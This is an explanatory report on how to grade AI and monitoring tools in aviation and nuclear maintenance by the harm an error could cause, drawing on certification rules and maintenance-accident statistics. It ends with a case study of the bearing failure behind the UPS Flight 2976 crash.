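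Advocates of oversight can also ask for less than full certification. An organisation could record the misses and keep the old versions of every model, whatever its grade, and reserve expensive testing for models whose errors could lead to an accident. At modest cost, this would stop models from keeping a low grade only because nobody had recorded their misses. Advocates would have to give up the claim that all support AI needs the same scrutiny.

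The commission had not made that claim either. It faulted the company for failing to apply its quality programme to other equipment in a way "consistent with the importance of those systems to safety", a standard that still allows some equipment to receive less attention. American nuclear regulators later took a similar approach in their Maintenance Rule, which requires monitoring of some equipment outside the safety class. Under this approach, someone has to decide how important each system is. At Three Mile Island the company had made that decision first, without precise criteria.

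## The case for grading each use by what an error could cause

The company that ran Three Mile Island judged the importance of its equipment without precise criteria. Supporters of a third view propose a criterion for AI, which is to grade each use by the worst that could happen if an output were wrong and nobody noticed. The grade doesn't depend on which department owns the software or whether anybody calls it "support". One model can have several grades, because a prediction that prompts an extra check can do far less harm than the same prediction used to cancel an inspection.

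Engineers already grade this way in several industries, though they wrote most of their schemes before AI came into maintenance.

### How airlines decide what to inspect

Most maintenance programmes for large airliners come from a method called MSG-3, named after the industry's Maintenance Steering Group. For each function of an aircraft system, analysts ask what would happen if it failed. According to Meissner and colleagues, the analysts first assign each possible failure to a failure effect category, based mainly on whether the crew would notice it during normal duties and whether it could affect safety. If the crew would not notice, the analysts also consider what would happen if a related system failed too, because a broken backup pump, for example, does no harm until the main pump stops.

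Failures fall into five categories. Those the crew would notice can affect safety, flight operations or only cost. Hidden failures either affect safety or do not.

The analysts then choose a maintenance task and an interval. An inspection qualifies only if it can reliably detect that the part is weakening, if the analysts can set a limit for rejecting the part, and if enough time passes between the first detectable sign and the failure. When a failure affects safety and no task would work, the manufacturer has to redesign the system. When it affects only cost, the airline may run the part until it breaks. Similar valves can therefore be treated very differently if one is in the brakes and the other is in the coffee maker.

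MSG-3 grades aircraft failures, not the software that predicts them. Those grades become relevant to the software when an airline wants it to take over a maintenance task. The international board that oversees MSG-3 has amended the method so that analysts can consider monitoring as an alternative to a scheduled task.

### What the FAA asks before it gives credit

The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022, last edited December 2025) describes how an American operator can get a maintenance credit. The manufacturer starts with the "root system", the part of the aircraft that the software monitors, such as the tyres, and classifies how bad its failure would be. This criticality classification affects how often the data must arrive, how securely they must travel and how good the analysis on the ground has to be. If the monitoring fulfils a regulatory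 requirement, the classification defaults to "Critical".

The intended use determines what permission the operator needs. An airline needs authorisation to treat monitoring as its only evidence that a system is in a safe condition, or to change its inspection programme based on the data. It needs none for tasks it has set itself that do not affect airworthiness. It may also act earlier than the manufacturer advises, as in the FAA's example of replacing a brake with 5 percent of its wear remaining instead of 2 percent to avoid a more expensive repair.

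Monitoring can never replace a "required inspection item", a check by a second qualified person on work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. The circular also asks some smaller operators to report faults that an approved system should have found but missed. These reports partly address the worry that nobody records what a low-graded tool misses, but only for tools that already have credit.

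### Helicopters and catastrophic failures

Helicopters have few backups for their rotors and gearboxes, so operators have long used health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) to record vibration in these parts. FAA guidance from 2003 (MG 15) covers credit for these systems. In the FAA presentation *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, Walz (2012) says an applicant must cover the equipment, the evidence that the credit is justified, and instructions for keeping the system working.

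The evidence needed depends on the severity of the failure. Meissner and colleagues explain that hazardous and major failures call for direct evidence, such as service experience or tests in which engineers deliberately damage a part and watch the response. For minor failures, analysis and comparison with other aircraft may be enough. MG 15 excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic from credit.

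European regulators have now dropped that exclusion. EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) no longer recognises MG 15 for vibration monitoring and allows credit even where an undetected failure would be catastrophic. The applicant works out the requirements in three steps:

1. Identify the damage that the system will look for and how bad the final failure would be if nobody detected it.
2. Look for reasons to depend less on the system, such as a separate inspection that would find the same damage, or evidence that the damage rarely starts.
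3. Set a limit on how often the monitoring may fail unnoticed, and a level from A (strictest) to D for the care taken in developing it.

If a failure would be catastrophic and nothing else is in place to catch the damage, the monitoring may break down unnoticed at most once per billion flight hours, and the development level is A. If an independent inspection gives at least one good chance of finding the damage, the limit relaxes to once per 10 million hours and the level to B. For a hazardous failure with the same inspection, the limit is once per 100,000 hours and the level is C.

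Manufacturers disliked the draft. In EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024), Airbus Helicopters objected that safety engineers normally grade the combination of a mechanical fault and a broken monitor, not the fault alone. Its example was damage that occurs once in 10 million flight hours and a monitor that fails equally rarely. Together they would cause one catastrophe in 100 trillion hours, when the usual limit is one in a billion. Airbus warned that manufacturers would have to duplicate or triplicate the equipment and would not bother.

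This multiplication assumes that both failures occur in the same hour, but a monitor can stay broken until somebody notices. If that takes 500 flight hours, the chance that the monitor is down at any given moment is about one in 20,000, and the combined risk is about one in 200 billion hours. That is still 200 times lower than the usual limit, which supports Airbus's point. EASA's final text accepts damage as frequent as one in 100,000 hours with the same limit on the monitor, so the combined risk is about one in 2 billion hours, only just inside the usual limit.

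### Software tools, AI usage levels and nuclear plants

Aircraft software developers face a similar problem with the tools they use on the ground. DO-330, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA, covers how to qualify such tools. Its companion, DO-178C, sets how strict the qualification must be, from level 1 (strictest) to level 5. The level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and what the developers do with the tool's output.

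| Use of the tool | Most critical aircraft software | Moderately critical (level C) |
|---|---|---|
| Produces code that flies, so it could insert an error | 1 | 3 |
| Checks the software, and developers use the result to skip a different check | 4 | 5 |
| Checks the software, and every other check stays | 5 | 5 |

A testing tool can therefore move from level 5 to level 4 with no change to its code, because the developers have stopped doing some other work. This closely resembles a maintenance credit. The table also shows that the effect matters most where the aircraft software is most critical. EASA mentions DO-330 as one way to assure the software that processes HUMS data on the ground.

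The international standards bodies ISO and IEC applied a similar idea to AI in a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which sorts AI by usage level. Level A is for AI inside a safety-related system, and level B is for AI that engineers use only while developing one. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that engineers have separated well enough to have no effect on it. A model that delays repairs to an emergency valve belongs in level C, even if it runs on a planner's laptop in another building. To claim level D, the organisation would have to show that a wrong prediction could not affect the valve. The report is guidance and does not oblige anyone to classify a maintenance model.

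The Maintenance Rule for American nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.65, covers equipment according to what its failure could cause. The NRC adopted the rule in 1991, and it took effect in 1996. Besides safety-related equipment, it covers anything that operators rely on in an accident and anything whose failure could disable safety-related equipment, shut down the reactor or set off a safety system. The trouble with the polishers at Three Mile Island led to a reactor shutdown, so the rule would have covered them. A plant must monitor this equipment against goals set in proportion to its importance for safety, or show that ordinary preventive maintenance keeps it working.

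The rule also applies to scheduling. Before maintenance starts, the plant must assess and manage the extra risk that the work creates. If an AI scheduler proposed taking two pumps out of service on the same night, the plant would have to assess the combined risk, whatever grade the scheduler had been given. But the rule does not grade the prediction software itself, and the plant may discover a poor model only through the equipment failures it misses.

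### One prediction, four uses

Suppose a helicopter's main gearbox gets its oil through a valve that wears slowly. If the valve sticks, the gearbox runs dry and seizes, which could be catastrophic because this helicopter has no backup oil supply. A worn valve sticks 250 flight hours after the first detectable sign of wear. Mechanics inspect the valve every 100 hours, and each inspection misses 10 percent of worn valves. A model that reads oil pressure and temperature after every flight never flags 5 percent of worn valves. All the misses are independent, and the figures are invented.

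Two or three inspections fall within the 250 hours, so several people in a row would have to miss the wear. Without the model, about 55 of every 10,000 worn valves fail before anyone notices the wear.

| Use of the prediction | Inspection that remains | Undetected failures per 10,000 worn valves | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every 100 hours | 55 | None |
| Adds an alert | Every 100 hours | 3 | Low |
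| Orders the repair queue | Every 100 hours | 55 or fewer | Low, if due dates hold |
| Lengthens the interval | Every 200 hours | 39 | High |
| Lengthens the interval further | Every 300 hours | 125 | Highest |
| Replaces the inspection | None | 500 | Highest |

The alert deserves a low grade because a missed detection leaves the mechanics no worse off than they were without it. The operator should still check that false alarms do not lead them to open healthy gearboxes too often.

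A model that ranks repair jobs determines which helicopter goes into the hangar first. A bad ranking only wastes time and money if every inspection still happens by its due date. But if the hangar is overbooked and the jobs at the bottom slip past their due dates, the ranking has lengthened the inspection interval for the helicopters the model rates healthiest, without anyone approving the change. A low risk grade is safe only if the planning software prevents jobs from being moved past their due dates.

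With this model, lengthening the interval to 200 hours gives a better result than today's inspections, but the result would be worse if the model missed more than about 7 percent of worn valves. At 300 hours, some valves wear out between inspections, and the result is worse even with this model. EASA's helicopter guidance treats the two intervals differently. An inspection every 200 hours always gives one chance to find the wear, so it can count as an independent check and relax the requirements to level B. An inspection every 300 hours does not guarantee that chance, so the model would need the same grade as if it had replaced the inspection.

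Replacing the inspection requires level A and no more than one unnoticed breakdown per billion hours. An inspector who misses 10 percent can still catch more than a model that misses 5 percent, because the inspector gets two or three attempts at each valve. Under MG 15, the FAA would give no credit for replacing the inspection or lengthening the interval, because the failure could be catastrophic.

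### Effects that nobody foresaw

The grades in this example were easy to assign because the example included the effect of a stuck valve. In practice, analysts have to work out the effect of a failure in advance. If they misjudge it, as happened with a bearing before the crash of UPS Flight 2976, in which AI played no part, the mistake carries through to every later step. Meissner and colleagues note that some kinds of wear are hard to observe when engineers write the requirements, so a monitoring system depends heavily on how well its designers understand the possible faults.

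Even specialists lack an agreed method for grading HUMS uses. Harrigan (2024), in *Criticality Determination of HUMS Applications for Life-Adjustment*, describes the lack of a clearly defined one as an obstacle to extending the lives of helicopter parts. The paper proposes a partly numerical method that starts from the part's fatigue data and how severe its failure would be, then allows for proven safeguards and hidden safety margins. The method excludes HUMS data, which is sensible because a monitoring error could otherwise lower the grade that determines how strictly engineers check the monitoring.

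General-purpose tools are harder still to grade. A mechanic may ask a manual-search tool for the correct torque for a seat bolt in the morning and for an engine mount in the afternoon, but only a wrong answer about the engine mount could bring down the aircraft. Nobody can grade each question in advance, so the operator has to grade the tool by the question where an error could do the most harm, or block it from answering the dangerous ones. The operator could also adopt a default, as the FAA does, and treat a use as critical until somebody has shown that it is not. This would catch some uses that nobody thought about, but it would also put many harmless ones through a review.

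### When advice becomes reliance

A tool's grade can go out of date without any change to the software, because people may come to rely on it for more critical work without anyone regrading it. The FAA presentation by Walz suggests an affordable way to develop monitoring for critical systems, which is to introduce it as "support critical", let it mature in service, then promote it to "flight critical". This is reasonable if somebody explicitly decides on the promotion and, as the presentation specifies, installs hardware that meets the higher standard.

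This could happen with the oil valve alert. At first the mechanics inspect every valve as carefully as before. After a year without surprises, automation bias leads them to look less closely. Suppose each inspection now misses half of the worn valves instead of 10 percent. Undetected failures would rise from 3 to about 94 per 10,000, more than the 55 without any model, even though the inspection interval, paperwork and grade had not changed.

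Regulators try to prevent drift mainly through documents and training. In its guidance, the FAA asks operators to teach staff which uses are for credit, to have a procedure for analysing changes to the monitored fleet, and to plan for missing data, which may mean going back to the manual task. An operator that has not done the task for years may have few mechanics who remember how.

EASA goes further with systems that only supply extra information. Their manuals must list the approved purposes, rule out replacing any required task and state that the installation brings no safety benefit. GPMS, a HUMS manufacturer, complained in the EASA consultation that this last statement "promotes a falsity", since the extra data can obviously prompt a useful repair. GPMS is probably right about the data, but the statement also stops operators from using an unproven benefit to justify cutting inspections,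 and EASA kept it. None of these measures would reveal that a mechanic had begun to look less closely. The operator would have to test the inspections to find that out.

### Proving that a monitoring system works

Once a use has a high grade, somebody has to show that the system is reliable enough for it. For airliners, the requirement to be "effective" is little help because the term is undefined. In *Certifiable Condition-Based Maintenance in Civil Aviation*, Meissner, Wicke and Wende include the principle that a replacement should detect faults at least as well as the task it replaces. This is hard to apply if nobody has measured how often the old inspection misses a fault. They also found no guidance on the minimum performance of a diagnosis or prediction.

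The European helicopter guidance is more specific and recommends that the time from clear detectability to failure be at least three times the longest interval between reviews of the data. For the oil valve, where that time is 250 hours, somebody would have to review the data at least every 83 hours. EASA also suggests how many pieces of direct evidence to collect, each usually a single test. For a catastrophic failure, the number ranges from four for a simple application with better performance to seven for a complex one with ordinary performance. After approval, the manufacturer follows the system in service on at least eight helicopters, for two years and 5,000 flight hours.

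These numbers are small. A monitor that missed one fault in ten would still pass seven tests out of seven about 48 percent of the time. The period in service adds little information about missed faults, because damage that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours would probably not appear in 5,000. It is more useful for finding lost data, unreliable sensors and too many false alarms.

In addition to the count, EASA requires the applicant to explain physically why the damage changes the vibration, consider the case that would be hardest to detect, and add safety margins where the results vary. This works well for a cracked gear tooth, because engineers understand how it affects vibration. A machine-learning model may find a pattern that nobody can explain, and the applicant then has to rely more on test results.

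Strict requirements are also expensive to meet. GPMS told EASA that earlier attempts to gain credit, notably at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, had cost millions for very small extensions of the time between overhauls. It feared that higher costs would leave more helicopters with no monitoring. EASA replied that it had added no requirements and that operators could still install systems without credit. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, likewise calls certification a barrier to wider use, though he finds recent developments encouraging.

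An international policy paper published by EASA (2023) made a modest change when it took effect in July 2023. It lets a helicopter's maintenance intervals depend on measurements from a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) approved for credit, such as the power that has passed through the rotor drive. The intervals can then be based on a record of how heavily the helicopter has been used instead of an assumption, and that record is easier to verify than a prediction of when a part will fail.

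## How often maintenance errors lead to accidents

The oversight that a maintenance model needs depends partly on how much maintenance errors contribute to accident risk. Studies over several decades have attributed about 3 to 15 percent of all aircraft accidents to maintenance, depending on the kind of flying and the method. They disagree about whether these accidents are deadlier than others. None of the studies counted errors by AI.

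### Airliners

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, keeps an official list of accidents on scheduled commercial flights by aircraft above 5.7 tonnes. In *A Preliminary Investigation of Maintenance Contributions to Commercial Air Transport Accidents*, Khan, Ayiei and colleagues (2020) reviewed the 1,277 accidents on the list from 2008 to 2019. Maintenance had contributed to 35 of them, about three a year worldwide. Khan and colleagues put the share at 2.8 percent, plus or minus 0.9.

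Seven of those 35 accidents (20 percent) were fatal, compared with 14.7 percent of all accidents on the list. At the average rate, about five would have been fatal. Chance could easily produce this gap, and the researchers found no significant difference when they tested it. Maintenance accidents fell by about 5 percent a year, while accidents as a whole fell by 2 percent.

*A Quantitative Study of Aircraft Maintenance Accidents in Commercial Air Transport* (Wild, 2023), by one of Khan's co-authors, used a much larger sample of 358 maintenance accidents between 1940 and 2020 from the Aviation Safety Network, a public database. Wild found them 1.7 times less fatal than aviation accidents in general, and this time the difference was statistically significant. But the share of maintenance accidents that were fatal also differed significantly between those before 1998 and those since, so an average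 over eighty years may describe neither period well.

American researchers found the opposite. *Analysis of trends in aviation maintenance risk* (Marais and Robichaud, 2012) examined 769 reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on passenger-airline accidents from 1999 to 2008. Maintenance accidents were about 6.5 times as likely to be fatal as accidents in general, and the fatal ones killed about 3.6 times as many people as fatal accidents in general. Together, these figures mean that the average maintenance accident killed roughly 23 times as many people as the average accident.

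The gap is much smaller over a longer period. In his Purdue University thesis, *The contribution of maintenance to aviation risk*, Robichaud linked maintenance to 7 percent of accidents and 16 percent of deaths since 1962, or a little over twice the average number of deaths per accident. He found maintenance accidents twice as likely to be fatal, compared with 6.5 times as likely in the later paper. Fatal airline crashes are rare in the United States, so a handful in one decade can change the ratio several-fold.

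IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) counts 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, eight of them fatal. There was one fatal accident in 2023. With so few fatal accidents, reclassifying a single crash by cause could double the share attributed to maintenance.

### Small private aircraft

General aviation, which covers civil flying other than airlines and charter flights, has far more accidents and so gives steadier figures. In *General Aviation Maintenance-Related Accidents*, a 2002 study for the FAA, Goldman, Fiedler and King examined the NTSB's 20,884 reports on general aviation accidents from 1988 to 1997. Investigators had listed at least one maintenance error as a cause or factor in 1,474 of them, or 7.1 percent. Those 1,474 accidents killed 504 people, or 6.8 percent of the 7,446 people killed in general aviation over the same years, which is close to their share of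 accidents.

Boyd and Stolzer (2015), in *Causes and Trends in Maintenance-Related Accidents in FAA-Certified Single Engine Piston Aircraft*, found 4.3 maintenance-related accidents per million flight hours in 1989–1993 and 3.7 in 2009–2013, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who flies 100 hours a year at the higher rate would have such an accident about once in 2,300 years. Accidents with other causes happened at a rate of 82 per million hours in 1989–1993. Over the full 25 years, maintenance contributed to 4.8 percent of accidents. Of these, 9.4 percent were fatal, compared with 11.1 percent of the other accidents, a difference that was also not significant.

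More recent work also finds little progress. *Static Rate of Failed Equipment-Related Fatal Accidents in General Aviation* (2025) found that the rate of fatal accidents that began with an equipment failure was about the same in 2014–2019 as in 1990–1995, while the rate from other causes fell. The ratio between the two periods was 0.99, but its margin of error runs from 0.58 to 1.68, so the data would also fit a fall of 40 percent or a rise of 60 percent.

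### Which failures kill

The number of accidents and the share that were fatal varied widely between parts of the aircraft. In the accidents Boyd and Stolzer studied, errors in work on the engine and its controls were the most common, at about half. Landing-gear errors contributed to 56 accidents, only one of them fatal, while airframe errors contributed to five, three of them fatal.

Goldman and colleagues found a similar pattern in the 295 accidents involving badly installed parts. Someone was hurt or killed in 5 of the 30 accidents involving landing gear, and in 27 of the 39 involving flight controls. The kind of mistake mattered much less. Fitting the wrong part was somewhat more likely to hurt people than leaving a part out, but the differences between kinds of mistake could be due to chance.

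Insley and Turkoglu, cited by Khan and colleagues, analysed maintenance-related accidents and serious incidents involving commercial aircraft from 2003 to 2017. The most common outcomes were aircraft leaving the runway, turning back in flight, and having trouble with the landing gear on the ground. Most of the failed systems were engines, landing gear or flight controls. In the fatal accidents, the main concerns were collisions, engine failures and inadequate maintenance procedures. In Australia, *Occurrence types* (2026), from the aviation regulator CASA, lists avionics and flight instruments among the most common types of occurrence, along with landing gear and engines.

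These breakdowns support grading each use of AI by the harm an error could cause. A model that plans landing-gear work would probably be involved in many more accidents than one that plans airframe inspections, but the airframe model could be more dangerous because 60 percent of airframe accidents were fatal. That figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from five accidents.

### Why the results disagree

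| Study | Accidents covered | Were maintenance accidents deadlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Airliners worldwide, 2008–2019 | Perhaps (20% fatal against 14.7%), but not significantly |
| Wild | Worldwide, 1940–2020 | No, 1.7 times less fatal |
| Marais and Robichaud | US passenger airlines, 1999–2008 | Yes, 6.5 times as likely to be fatal |
| Robichaud | US accidents since 1962 | Yes, twice as likely to be fatal |
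| Goldman and colleagues | US general aviation, 1988–1997 | About the same, by share of deaths |
| Boyd and Stolzer | US single-engine piston aircraft, 1989–2013 | No significant difference (9.4% against 11.1%) |

Part of the conflict comes from what each researcher compared maintenance accidents with. Under the NTSB's definition, an accident happens when someone on a flight dies or is seriously hurt, or when the aircraft suffers substantial damage. A flight on which a passenger breaks an ankle in turbulence therefore counts. Turbulence is the second most common cause of accidents in ICAO's statistics, but it rarely kills anyone. Including these accidents lowers the share of all accidents that are fatal, which makes maintenance accidents look deadlier by comparison. A database with fewer minor accidents would make them look less deadly, and this may explain some of the difference between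 Khan's result and Wild's.

The lists also differ in length, with ICAO's averaging 106 accidents a year over Khan's period and IATA's averaging 48 over the past ten years. IATA revised its definition of an accident in 2023 and again in 2025, and warns that its current figures do not exactly match earlier editions. Manufacturers use other criteria, and Airbus's *A Statistical analysis of commercial aviation accidents 2026* (2026) covers only Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers. That leaves out turboprops, which had 15 of IATA's 51 accidents in 2025, and Russian aircraft. Khan and colleagues found that the Russian maker Ilyushin's share of maintenance accidents was ten times its share of all accidents, so Airbus's list would miss some of the worst cases.

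Sources define "maintenance-related" differently. Goldman and colleagues relied on the codes NTSB investigators assigned to each accident. Boyd and Stolzer found that those codes missed many accidents that involved maintenance and included others that did not, so they searched the investigators' summaries for words such as "installation" and "overhaul" instead. They also studied a narrower group of aircraft, and they think these choices explain why their figure of 4.8 percent is lower than the FAA's 7.1 percent. A pilots' association puts the figure for 2010 at 15 percent, but it counts every mechanical failure as well as maintenance errors.

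Some failures are hard to blame on anyone. In the 2025 study of equipment failures, inadequate maintenance contributed to 23 percent of fatal engine failures in factory-built aircraft, while fatigue or corrosion contributed to 60 percent. Most of the broken parts were deep inside the engine, where an annual inspection doesn't reach, and more than 90 percent of the engines had run for less time than the manufacturer recommends before an overhaul. Most analysts would not blame a mechanic for missing a crack that nobody was required to look for. If the owner had bought an AI model that was supposed to detect the crack, the same accident might count as a maintenance failure.

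IATA now puts a growing number of accidents into a catch-all category because their final reports are incomplete or were never published, which adds to the uncertainty. Khan's method depends on written accounts, so an accident whose account never mentions maintenance would not appear among the 35. The 2.8 percent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### The first hours after an inspection

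Supporters of lighter oversight argue that unnecessary inspections cause faults, and accident data offer some support. Boyd and Stolzer found that a quarter of the maintenance accidents they could date came within a month of the annual inspection, and half within three months. Khan and colleagues cite a helicopter study in which 31 percent of maintenance-related accidents happened within ten flight hours of the maintenance.

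Raw counts like these can mislead because many private aircraft fly only a few dozen hours between inspections, so most of their accidents of any kind happen soon after one. Scarpazza and Hutter corrected for this in *Quantifying the Risk of Accidents and Serious Incidents Due to Maintenance* (2025). Their results appear in *Quantifying maintenance risk*, a column in the magazine of AOPA, the American pilots' association. From 16,635 accidents and serious incidents between 2008 and 2024 for which the time since the last inspection was known, they selected 983 that investigators blamed only on the aircraft and 579 that they blamed only on people. Pilots should be no more likely to make mistakes just after an inspection than later, so the timing of the accidents blamed on people shows how much flying happens at each stage after an inspection.

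In the first hour after an inspection, the risk of an aircraft failure was 33.8 percent higher than that baseline. It fell to the baseline after 31 hours and reached its lowest point, 43.6 percent below the baseline, at 188 hours. It then rose, passing the baseline again at 327 hours.

The correction is clever, but it depends on the assumption about pilots. A pilot whose aircraft has spent weeks in a workshop may be out of practice, which would raise the baseline just after inspections and hide part of the effect. The later part of the curve is even less certain because flying-school aircraft that need an inspection every 100 hours never reach it.

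Mike Busch, who wrote the column and runs a maintenance advice company, suggests that inspections every 300 hours or 24 months might be safer than today's 100 hours or 12 months. The data aren't enough to tell whether he is right, because they include failures that followed an inspection but not the cracks that inspectors found and mechanics repaired. The rise in risk after 188 hours also suggests that inspections are useful. An AI model could lower the risk by cancelling only the pointless inspections, if it could identify them.

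### What accident records leave out

For every accident there are many errors that somebody caught or that did no lasting damage. The British regulator, the CAA, analysed 3,982 reports of maintenance errors on large jets from 1996 to 2006, about one a day. CASA's *Sector demographics and activity* (2026) counts 91 accidents, 130 serious incidents and 2,081 lesser incidents connected with maintenance in Australia from 2014 to 2025. None of the 91 accidents was fatal. About 18 would have been if the share were a fifth, as in Khan's sample, so the Australian category probably includes much milder events than Khan's sample does.

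EASA's *Advanced statistics for aeroplanes* covers the largest collection, more than 410,000 European reports on large commercial aeroplanes from 2019 to 2023. An aircraft system failed or malfunctioned in 81,913 of them, and 32 of those were accidents. Maintenance was recorded as a cause in 12,581 of the system failure reports, design in 705 and production in 243. Maintenance therefore appears in 93 percent of the reports that list any of the three. But five in six reports of a system failure list none of them, and a mechanic's mistake may be easier to identify than a weak design. Reports also miss the errors that colleagues quietly fix, as in the survey Hobbs described.

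These records can't show how many errors came from software, let alone from AI. Khan and colleagues sorted accidents by problems such as wrong installation, engine trouble and failure to follow mandatory safety instructions, with no category for the tool that a planner or mechanic had used. Investigators often leave out much simpler facts. Of the reports on the 295 installation accidents that Goldman and colleagues reviewed, only 34 mentioned whether a certified mechanic had done the work. Investigators who omit that are unlikely to record which program scheduled the work.

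Accident statistics also omit the accidents that maintenance prevented. The low share of airline accidents attributed to maintenance errors comes from a system in which mechanics still carry out the required inspections, and much of it may be due to those inspections. It is good evidence that maintenance with today's checks is safe, and that stricter oversight of a model that only adds alerts could prevent few airline accidents, but it is poor evidence about the risk of a model that replaces a check. To estimate that risk, researchers would need to know how many flights had taken place after a model postponed or cancelled an inspection. Without that number, they could not calculate an accident rate even if investigators had traced a crash to a model.

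## What a "no safety issue" label did before the UPS Flight 2976 crash

UPS Flight 2976, a cargo flight, crashed after losing an engine while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4, 2025. AI played no part, but the crash is a good test of whether a low grade weakens oversight. Boeing had reviewed the same kind of failure 18 years earlier and judged it "not a safety issue", and investigators have released enough documents and testimony to trace what happened after that judgement.

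As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not published a final report or a probable cause. When the agency closed a two-day hearing in May, its chair, Jennifer Homendy, hoped to have answers by May 2027 (NTSB, 2026). Much of the evidence about the decisions comes from Boeing, UPS and the FAA, which each have an interest in who is blamed.

### Two lugs and one bearing

The aircraft was an MD-11, which has an engine under each wing and a third in its tail. A structure called a pylon holds each wing engine and attaches to the wing at two points. At the rear point, a single steel bearing fills the holes in two side-by-side metal lugs, and a bolt through the bearing fastens the lugs to the wing. The bearing's outer ring, or race, had a groove for grease around its inner surface.

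During the MD-11's development, the pylon's supplier, Rohr, analysed how well the structure would tolerate damage, as the FAA required. According to Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), Rohr classified the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, which are parts whose failure could be catastrophic for the aircraft.

The distinction made sense in theory because the lugs hold the engine on, whereas a race that cracks in two stays trapped inside them and still carries some load. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that an FAA witness still said at the hearing that a bearing failure "does not directly result in failure of the aft lugs". The witness added that a broken bearing could make the lugs more prone to fatigue, the slow growth of cracks under repeated loads, and so bearing failures should have had the higher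 grade. The word "directly" causes the same problem here as in the definition of a safety-critical system.

Boeing, which took over the MD-11 when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997, also expected that if one of the two lugs broke, the other would keep the engine attached. That expectation is sound when the lugs break for unrelated reasons. But when a race splits, its halves shift and the load no longer spreads evenly, which strains both lugs. The second lug was then a weaker safeguard than it looked, just as a second inspection adds less when it tends to miss the same faults as the first.

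### The 2007 verdict

Boeing first learned of a broken bearing race on an MD-11 in 2002, from an operator that investigators have not named. The race had split in half and the forward lug was bent, leaving a gap of 0.032 inches between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing recommended replacing the bearing immediately and replacing the whole bulkhead, which includes the lugs, at the next heavy maintenance visit. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing put the event through its continued operational safety process, in which an internal board reviews problems on aircraft in service and the company reports them to the FAA. Boeing no longer has the analysis it made at the time.

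In August 2007, FedEx reported a second broken race to the FAA. Boeing approved the replacement as a major repair, but there is no sign that anyone at Boeing knew the old bearing had broken.

A month later, mechanics working on a third operator's MD-11 found a broken race and a cracked lug. The aircraft had made only 6,058 cycles (take-offs and landings, counted as pairs). The crack was too large to smooth away, so Boeing again recommended a new bulkhead. This time its safety review board did consider the problem and ruled it "not a safety issue", reasoning that a broken bearing would leave the lug joint intact.

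Boeing told the FAA that its analysis showed practically no growth in the lug crack and that the joint would hold on one lug. It also said the existing visual inspections would find any problem. Operators had to do a general inspection and a detailed one, each every 60 months on alternating schedules, so a trained mechanic would look at the joint every 30 months.

The inspection argument did not fit UPS's practice. Its maintenance programme called for both inspections every 72 months, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*, and a contractor last did them on the accident aircraft in 2021, about four years before the crash. ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reports that the contractor, STE San Antonio Aerospace, says UPS required its mechanics to check for corrosion but not for signs of a failed bearing.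 The bearing also sits deep inside the structure, and its race normally lies flush with the lugs, so mechanics could see a break only after the halves of the race had moved far enough to stick out.

What the FAA knew about the crack is less clear. Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser on the safety of aircraft in service, testified that news of an actual crack in the lug never entered the reporting process. If it had, she said, "the determination might very well have been different". Boeing's stated reasons mention a lug-crack analysis, so someone had considered that the lug could crack. But the regulator could not have learned from a calculation of slow crack growth that a crack had already appeared after 6,058 cycles. STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026) quotes a law firm that represents seven victims' families as saying that Boeing's board concluded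 in 2007 that a failed bearing could damage the lugs. If that is right, Boeing knew the damage was possible and misjudged its consequences.

### Two letters to the airlines

Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove where the cracks had started, and recommended the new part to operators in a May 2008 service letter. Manufacturers typically use service letters for information, and keep service bulletins and alert service bulletins for notable or critical safety problems. Boeing described one incident in the letter, left out the cracked lug, and wrote that current inspections "are sufficient" to detect a complete failure of the race. UPS evaluated the letter and decided that no action was needed.

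Boeing received three more reports within nine months, one of them about a UPS aircraft. It filed the UPS report as an extension of the 2007 case rather than a new case, which the rules then allowed. Today, similar events would become separate cases, and several cases could prompt the FAA to do its own review. The lugs on another aircraft had bent, leaving a 0.027-inch gap. Technicians used electrical currents to check the lugs for hidden cracks and found none.

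In February 2011 Boeing updated the letter to tell operators about four failures on three aircraft, all starting at the groove, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Boeing said the failures would not create "a safety of flight condition". It recommended the new bearing whenever an old one wore out but did not prohibit fitting another of the old design. The update again left out the damage to the lugs. UPS reviewed it and reached the same conclusion as in 2008. The bearing on the aircraft that crashed appears to have been of the old design.

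The improved inspection was also not compulsory. UPS says Boeing added it to the MD-11 maintenance manual, which explains how to do tasks, but never to the federally approved schedule of tasks that airlines must do.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator, said that a 1980 bulletin from McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's original manufacturer, called a failure of this bearing a safety-of-flight condition. The bulletin was issued ten years before the MD-11 entered service. The "no safety issue" label may therefore have replaced a more serious one.

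### The postponed inspection

The lugs, unlike the bearing, were classified strictly. The FAA required airlines to inspect them with special techniques that can find hidden cracks, starting when an aircraft reached 19,900 cycles. In 2014 Boeing applied to raise the inspection thresholds for 104 of the MD-11's principal structural elements, including the lugs, whose threshold would rise to 29,260 cycles. This would let airlines do more of their major maintenance in one visit. Boeing supported the change with a fatigue calculation based on data from the aircraft's original certification, and the FAA approved it.

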